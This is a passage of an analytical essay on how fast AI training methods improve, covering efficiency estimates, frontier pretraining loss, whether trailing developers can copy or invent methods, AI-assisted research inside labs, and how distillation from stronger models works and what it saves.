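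Post-training is the weakest part of all these estimates. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, gives an informal figure of 3-fold a year for post-training but gives no reasoning for it.

Epoch AI also questioned its own estimate of 10-fold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. Better training data and methods that help more at larger scales may each explain part of the difference.

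Controlled experiments give much lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. These gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under 2-fold a year. The experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues imply 2.23-fold a year at around 10²³ FLOP, though this is extrapolated from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP. Karpathy's nanochat showed a gain of roughly 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

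These results cover less than the higher ones, so the two don't conflict. Patel and Han studied pretraining alone and did not test synthetic data, while MIRI's figures include post-training, distillation and the effect of longer answers. A follower can use all of those, so about 10-fold or 20-fold seems a more realistic estimate for catch-up than 2-fold. But 10-fold is probably too high an estimate of how fast the basic methods of training improve.

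Developers' own figures are hard to compare with any of these. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, far more than the known improvements could explain. It suggests that Amodei may have counted some gains twice. When a company enlarges its cluster, for instance, its chips may spend more time waiting for each other until engineers fix the problem. The company might count the fix as an algorithmic gain, even though an outsider would already have counted the extra chips as growth in compute. Some readers of the essay replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate, with slower progress earlier.

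### The forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80 percent interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

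The deadline has passed, but the result is still unknown. Artificial Analysis has changed its tests, so a score of 65 now means something different. Even Claude Opus 5.5 gets only 58 on the current version at maximum effort. Settling the question would require running the old ten benchmarks on small models from before the deadline whose training compute is known. To match MIRI's central figure, one of these models would need to score as well as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's training compute.

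Even a clear result would do less to settle the disagreement than it might seem, because the critic's central forecast, which amounts to a 13-fold reduction, is close to MIRI's. If progress had been only 3-fold, the answer would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is inside MIRI's interval and only just outside the critic's.

### Falling prices for using models

The price of using models has also fallen quickly, though this is a different measure of progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast the price of completing a benchmark fell among models with similar scores. It calculated that price by multiplying archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the number of tokens each model needed. For the models that offered the best performance for the money, the price of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year.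 Across all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

Part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips and part from competition between sellers. To isolate the technical gain, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any company can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about 3-fold a year. The older estimate for pretraining is similar, but only by coincidence, because it measures the compute needed to train a model rather than the cost of running one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in running costs to small models distilled from ever better large ones.

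The rate at which prices fell varied a lot with model quality. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. The software engineering comparison included only 19 models, too few to rule out the possibility that there was no progress.

The price per token at a fixed score fell faster still, by 82-fold a year in MIRI's weighted average. This overstates users' savings because newer models write many more tokens per answer. Users have also moved to more demanding models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the typical cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

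### Pretraining loss at the frontier

Until recently, outsiders had almost no data on how fast the leaders' pretraining was improving. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have not had post-training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of its own code that they had not seen in training. The loss is measured as *log-perplexity*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

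GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

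In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

Training did not necessarily become more efficient seven times as fast, because loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods, and OpenAI did not publish the compute. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effects of compute and methods. Still, the power law from the first section makes the acceleration more striking. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the last. A faster fall therefore means that effective compute grew much faster, unless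 the measurements are misleading or the scaling relation changed.

A backlog of research at OpenAI may explain at least some of the jump. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026, close to the break in the METR chart, it had a model called Spud, which its co-founder Greg Brockman described as bringing together the results of two years of research. OpenAI may simply have solved its problems with large training runs, applied the methods it had saved up, and used compute it already had. This fits Mowshowitz's (2026) observation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If much of the jump came from this backlog, the rate of progress since February is a poor guide to the next few years.

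The measurements also have faults. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and losses per token are not comparable across that change without a correction. Mowshowitz notes that the held-out text is small, as OpenAI admits, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this. A fault that affected only the early models could not explain a drop that began in 2026.

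A larger limitation is that loss covers only pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has the same reservation about loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time.

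Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a loss curve misses. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, scores rose by 6.9 ECI points a year between models with equally good base models. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would not show up in loss. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web text, which makes OpenAI's choice of code less of a concern. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

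A capability index includes that missing half, so it allows a crude estimate of the frontier-advancing gain. Epoch AI's trend for the best models is 16.6 ECI points a year. If training compute at the frontier grew 4.5-fold a year (0.65 orders of magnitude) and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, then effective compute grew by 1.66 orders of magnitude a year. Better methods account for the remaining 1.0 or so, which is about a 10-fold gain. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points instead, the gain is only about 3-fold. Both figures include whatever the models gained from longer reasoning, so the gain from more efficient training alone is smaller.

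That trend has become steeper. Epoch AI tested four capability measures and found an acceleration in three of them, around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more inference compute. The exception was a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. If so, the later change may be Anthropic's delayed benefit from reasoning training, whereas many observers credit AI systems that help with AI research. Data on individual companies are sparse and noisy, so the public scores can't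 yet show which explanation is right.

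## New methods, copied methods and who can use them

A developer with less compute than its rivals can invent better methods, copy the leader's, or train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI judges each option by whether it helps followers much more than leaders, since a method that helps everyone equally does not narrow the gap. A tenfold gap in compute is realistic, given that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), combined.

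### Who invents new methods

Having little compute can encourage invention. A developer with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails, while a leader has reason to stay with methods it trusts. One example is DeepSeek's memory-saving change to *attention*, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the others. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, point out that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. But Llama 3.1 has a reputation for inefficient training, so DeepSeek's result doesn't show that a follower can be more efficient than the best leaders.

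Inventing methods also takes compute. Epoch AI notes that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a leader with more compute can test more ideas, and at larger sizes. Leaders also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI therefore thinks followers are, if anything, likely to invent more slowly than leaders. It notes that modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

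That record doesn't prove that the inventors needed their compute. The larger of the two original Transformers took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train in 2017, about a millionth of what GPT-4 took. Many laboratories could have trained it, but only a few later had enough compute to use the Transformer at the scale where it was most valuable.

### Methods that work better at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran *ablations* on a small Transformer, removing or replacing one component at a time. Most components gave less than a 2-fold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from switching from the older LSTM design, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for three improvements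 they did not test raised the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a power law to each:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

A tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss above the minimum of 1.9 by 19 percent for a Transformer but only 14 percent for an LSTM. A developer with ten times its rival's compute therefore had a bigger advantage after both switched from LSTMs to Transformers.

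Setting the two formulas equal gives the efficiency gain, which grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The gain is 7.9-fold at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29-fold at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in the current version of the paper, slightly higher than in the earlier version.

A second improvement, from 2022, also helped large developers most. It corrected the mistake of making models too big for the amount of text they were trained on, which had lost developers more efficiency the more compute they used. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3.7-fold gain from this correction and a 352-fold gain from the Transformer. Smaller improvements multiply these gains by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. A developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained about 20-fold, less than it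 would have gained from ten years of better chips.

The 3,360-fold figure is fragile because it extrapolates from small experiments to training runs more than 400,000 times as large as the 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP comparison. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the figure could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also put little work into training large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with size, but they don't reliably show how large it is in today's models.

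Leaders and followers now both use Transformers, so today's gap depends more on whether newer methods also work better at scale. *Mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, may be one such method. Forethought cites two estimates of its gain, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one paper and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in another. The estimates differ, but the gain grew with compute in both papers. Reasoning training probably also needs a certain scale, because a model that never solves a problem produces no successes to reinforce.

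Some improvements help small developers more than large ones. Forethought cites evidence that filtering training text helps small training runs but stops helping once a developer has enough compute.

### Experiments at two model sizes

Sanderson and colleagues call a method *compute-independent* if it helps about equally at every scale, and *compute-dependent* if most of its benefit appears only at large scale. They tested several methods on two versions of a small language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They measured each method's gain by dividing the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach a given loss by the number needed with the new method. A value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

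| Method | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a stable range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of tokens) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster implementation of attention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
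| Sparse attention (relates each token to only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The results fit the framework only loosely. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and neither compute-dependent method beat the ordinary model at either size. The evidence that compute-dependent methods help at larger scales comes from published results. Using the original Transformer paper's translation tests, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain.

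Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that large developers have an advantage in finding such methods as well as in using them. A small laboratory might try sparse attention, see training get worse and drop the idea. The economist and AI forecaster Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outsiders have.

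This advantage may not last. Forethought argues that compute-dependent methods become easier to find as compute grows, because even a poor implementation eventually beats a well-tuned older method. With today's compute, for example, a badly built Transformer would outperform an LSTM. A follower whose compute is growing could therefore find the same methods a few years later without copying anyone.

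### How much efficiency is proprietary

If a leader's efficiency comes from secrets, followers have something to gain by copying them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release period and developer:

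log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(*C*) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers, after correcting for guessing. The period effect measures progress common to the whole field. An effect of size *x* is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*x*/0.79).

Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold over the period. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as a group of small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. Models from the same company differed nearly as much. After accounting for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Evidently, a company's good methods don't benefit all its models equally.

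These differences mattered less at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30 to 85 percent, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company methods 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3. By contrast, the compute required for the smallest model from a major developer able to score at least 15 percent fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company methods contributing about equally. Proprietary methods therefore seem to have done more to reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities than to extend the frontier.

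The compute figures for closed models are doubtful, though. Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. If their figure is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1, still most of the improvement. Compute also remained the main factor when they left out all models with compute figures from that source.

The study is less informative about the leaders' secret methods. Its estimates imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but the margins of error are so wide that their true advantage could be zero. The company effect also includes the benefit of training on a stronger model's outputs, so it doesn't measure invention alone. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten in their data, compute explained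 less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

### How methods spread

Methods spread when researchers publish papers, talk to each other or change jobs. A new product can also help competitors by proving that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others have reason to put more effort into the same problem.

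A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, while knowing only the broad outline of its design. The team built its program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's exact architecture and training procedure in July 2021, on the same day that RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold was still clearly worse, scoring about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. It used perhaps half the training compute.

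Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead was longer than the public dates imply. If the story about Anthropic is true, the fastest company to copy the method was another one with plenty of compute.

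A follower that knew exactly how a new model worked on its release day would still need to train its own, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't saved them most of the work of research. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a 10 percent rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3 percent. Market value is a very different measure from training efficiency, but an effect of that size gives little reason to think copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

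Leaders can copy followers as well. DeepSeek publishes its models and many of its methods, and researchers at OpenAI or Google can read about them. Staff also move in both directions, with some leaving OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI and many academics joining the leading developers. If a follower's method works better at scale, a leader that adopts it gains more from it than the follower did. Copying narrows the gap only to the extent that followers learn more from leaders than leaders learn from them. That seems likely when a leader has just made a major discovery such as reasoning training, but less likely for the steady flow of smaller improvements.

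### Whether AI-assisted research widens the lead

Leaders may also gain an advantage by using their own models to do research. They can run more copies of better models than followers can, so their research could speed up more even if the ratio of compute between them stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

Since then, use of these tools has grown quickly. By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent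 of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index of research automation. By August 2026 the company's model Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. None of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude itself rated how automated each type of task was, so the result depends partly on how well Claude judges its own role.

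Neither company's figures directly measure how much faster research is going. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder notes that the real productivity gain is unclear. In August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but did not think the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). OpenAI also expects overall progress to be slower than its usage figures might suggest. Researchers still have to decide what to work on, and experiments still need compute, which may become a tighter limit as agents take over other work.

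Suppose better methods normally make training 3 times as efficient each year. A leader doing research at twice the normal speed would gain 9-fold in a year, and its efficiency advantage over a follower working at the normal speed would triple. At 1.5 times the normal speed, the leader would gain 5.2-fold and its advantage would grow about 1.7-fold. Over several years, an advantage growing at that rate could matter as much as a tenfold difference in compute.

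The real effect is probably smaller so far, because followers use AI too, including many of the leaders' released models. Agents are also better at well-defined tasks than at choosing research directions. Reproducing a known method is mostly well-defined work, so agents may help with copying at least as much as with invention. The leaders' advantage comes from their unreleased models and from enough compute to run many agents and test ideas. That advantage would grow if agents became good at finding new methods, or if leaders kept their best models unreleased for longer.

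Outside checks have not settled how large the speed-up is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had access to extensive private data for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret it. The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it contained "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

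## Distillation: learning from a stronger model's outputs

A trailing developer can send questions to a leader's model, collect the answers and train its own model on them, without knowing how the leader's model works. Most people now call this *distillation*, with the stronger model as the *teacher* and the other as the *student*. Epoch AI considers it the most convincing explanation of how developers with little compute might keep up with the leaders.

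*Beyond Imitation* (2026) traces distillation to work from 2006 and 2015 on training small networks to reproduce larger ones' predictions. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, built on that work in 2019. By 2023 researchers were also training small language models on the written-out reasoning of large ones, the form of distillation that matters most to trailing developers today.

### From prompts to a trained student

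The developer first needs a set of prompts, usually around a million, according to Nathan Lambert in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, says finding good prompts is now often the hardest part, especially if the developer also wants to use them for reinforcement learning later.

Next, the developer collects the teacher's responses. For mathematics or programming, the most useful part is the *reasoning trace*, the working a model writes out before its final answer. OpenAI and Google hide these traces from users by default, so an outsider has to get around this restriction. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the traces.

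The developer then throws out the bad responses. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced R1, DeepSeek describes sampling several responses to each prompt from a version of R1 partway through training, keeping only the correct ones, and removing reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others on tasks such as writing and translation, mostly using the methods and data behind its earlier V3 model. The full set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total.

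The student learns from this text much as it did in pretraining, by predicting each token from the ones before it. DeepSeek trained its students on the data for two or three passes.

Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning. In the version DeepSeek used for R1, the model writes 16 answers to a question, a program scores them, and the training procedure compares each score with the rest of the group:

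advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that question. Distillation helps because a student trained on the teacher's solutions will sometimes get a hard question right. DeepSeek did not apply this last stage, reinforcement learning, to its distilled models, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

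### Probabilities and text

Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a teacher model gives "big" a probability of 70 percent, "large" 25 percent, and everything else 5 percent in total, then writes "big". Someone who has the full probabilities, and not just the text, also learns that "large" would have been a reasonable choice and that thousands of other tokens would not.

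The two kinds of training use different losses. If *q* is the student's probability for a token and *p* is the teacher's, then at each position

loss from text = −log *q*(token the teacher wrote)

loss from probabilities = −Σ *p*(token) × log *q*(token)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The second is distillation in its original, technical sense. Outsiders can't do it with the leaders' closed models, because the companies don't give customers the necessary probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter, therefore prefers the term "synthetic data" for what followers do. An open-weight teacher has no such restriction, since anyone who can run it can read all its probabilities.

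Epoch AI describes the R1 experiments as using full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on text. The results are therefore a fair guide to what an outsider could do with a good supply of reasoning traces.

Full probabilities also make *on-policy distillation* possible. The student generates its own answer, and the teacher calculates how likely each possible next token is at every point. This corrects the student's own mistakes, including those in situations that never come up in the teacher's answers. Alibaba trains its small vision models first on the teacher's text and then with this method, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward for an entire answer, whereas on-policy distillation gives a signal for every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the much faster learning of on-policy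 distillation to this difference.

### How much compute it saves

DeepSeek trained several student models on text generated by R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total. Four of the students were built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right on a high-school mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500) and the science test GPQA Diamond.

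| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (for comparison) | not public | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

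Distillation replaced R1's compute-intensive reasoning training and took very little compute itself. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 32-billion-parameter model for two or three passes over 4.3 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. But the student still needed a good base model, and DeepSeek used one that Alibaba had already pretrained. If that model was trained on 18 trillion tokens, like the 72B model in the same family, its pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for R1 in total.

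DeepSeek also tested whether the 32B model could do as well without a teacher. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the same base model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled version.

Alibaba ran a closer comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's text and scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800, about a tenth as many. The 1,800 hours can't include training the teacher, however. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities, so a follower couldn't use it on a closed model.

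More recent experiments support this. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student went from 10 percent to more than 41 percent on AIME within 150 training updates. With reinforcement learning alone, it reached about 25 percent after 150 updates and 35 percent after 240. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), the student soon picked up its teacher's more concise reasoning, so each training step took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning, even though it also involved running a larger teacher.

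All these comparisons treat the teacher as free. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, asked what happens when it isn't. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using full probabilities, and counted three costs:

total compute = training the student + running the teacher + training the teacher

Even running an existing teacher can take more compute than training the student. Training a 1-billion-parameter student takes about 6 billion FLOP per token, while getting a 10-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities for that token takes about 20 billion. If the teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary pretraining up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that point, ordinary pretraining did at least as well. If the developer had to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary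 pretraining was always better.

A follower doesn't have to pay to train the teacher, because the leader already has. The experiments measured only pretraining loss, though. Training on reasoning traces probably saves more, because they contain problem-solving methods that are rare in ordinary text.

Distillation's saving across a broad range of abilities matters most to followers, but there is little evidence on its size. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into the Qwen2.5 models reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. It is suspicious of such a large difference between two tests. In a broader comparison, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI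 treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. From this and the small size of OpenAI's mini models, it tentatively concludes that distillation can make training several times as efficient.

### What a student learns

The benefits of distillation can be uneven across tasks. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but it was well behind on GPQA Diamond and solved only about half as many problems on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Judging it by its mathematics scores alone would greatly overestimate its abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

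Distillation seems to transfer reasoning better than factual knowledge. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) tested this in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, using a 1-billion-parameter student and teachers of up to 13 billion parameters. The larger teachers had more factual knowledge than the student, so a lack of knowledge in the teachers doesn't explain the result. Moderate distillation during pretraining improved both reasoning and factual recall, as did a modified method in mid-training, so the trade-off can be avoided.

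In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) measured both the reliability and the range of small models: how often they answered mathematics questions correctly in one attempt, and how many questions they could solve at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised one model's single-attempt accuracy from 62.6 to 74.8 percent. Training the original model on the improved model's answers raised it to 74.2 percent, so almost the entire gain was transferred through text. Training the original model on its own correct answers raised it only to 63.4 percent.

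The second measure, the range of questions a model can solve, was harder to improve. Kim and colleagues trained a student only on questions that the base model could already solve some of the time, and it became more reliable but didn't solve a wider range. A student that DeepSeek had trained on its full set of 800,000 examples did solve a wider range, which Kim and colleagues attribute to new knowledge in DeepSeek's data. If they are right, a follower that wants new abilities needs a broad collection of material from its teacher, not just a few good examples of how to reason.

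The strongest teacher often does not produce the best student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many teacher-student pairs and found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. R1 was a poor teacher for a 3-billion-parameter student, and teachers from an unfamiliar model family often did badly. Busbridge and colleagues saw a similar effect in pretraining, known as the *capacity gap*. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for the student to reproduce, and eventually the student gets worse. This is probably less of a problem for a follower's largest models than for small ones that run on a laptop.

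Some of a teacher's performance also comes from inference compute. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher called a model between 3 and 85 times for each problem, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student was trained on the resulting solutions. More calls nearly always improved the teacher's performance but had no clear effect on the student's. More data, longer training and adjusting more of the student's parameters didn't close the gap between them. However, a 4-billion-parameter student did better than the teacher.

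### Students that pass their teachers

Many students have outperformed the models they learned from. Besides that 4-billion-parameter model, a student with 0.6 billion parameters beat its 8-billion-parameter teacher on logic puzzles in the reverse distillation experiments, and some students in *Distillation Scaling Laws* achieved a lower loss than their teachers.

Filtering is one likely reason a student model can outperform its teacher. R1 gets about 80 percent of AIME questions right, so a developer that keeps only its correct answers gets better training data than R1's average output. A student can also be larger than its teacher, learn from several teachers with different strengths, or improve further through reinforcement learning.

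Commercial models can also outperform their suspected teachers. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten security flaws that Lebovic's team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it is suspected of being distilled from. The flaws weren't public, so Z.ai could hardly have trained its model on the answers. However, ten scenarios in one field are weak evidence of general ability, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM 5.1.

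A student model that surpasses its teacher may still trail the leading developer, which may have a better model by the time the student is ready. Leading developers can also distill their own models. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was for a time better than its larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. Leading developers also keep some models for internal use and generate training data with them, so their students can have better teachers than anyone else's.

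### How much followers depend on it

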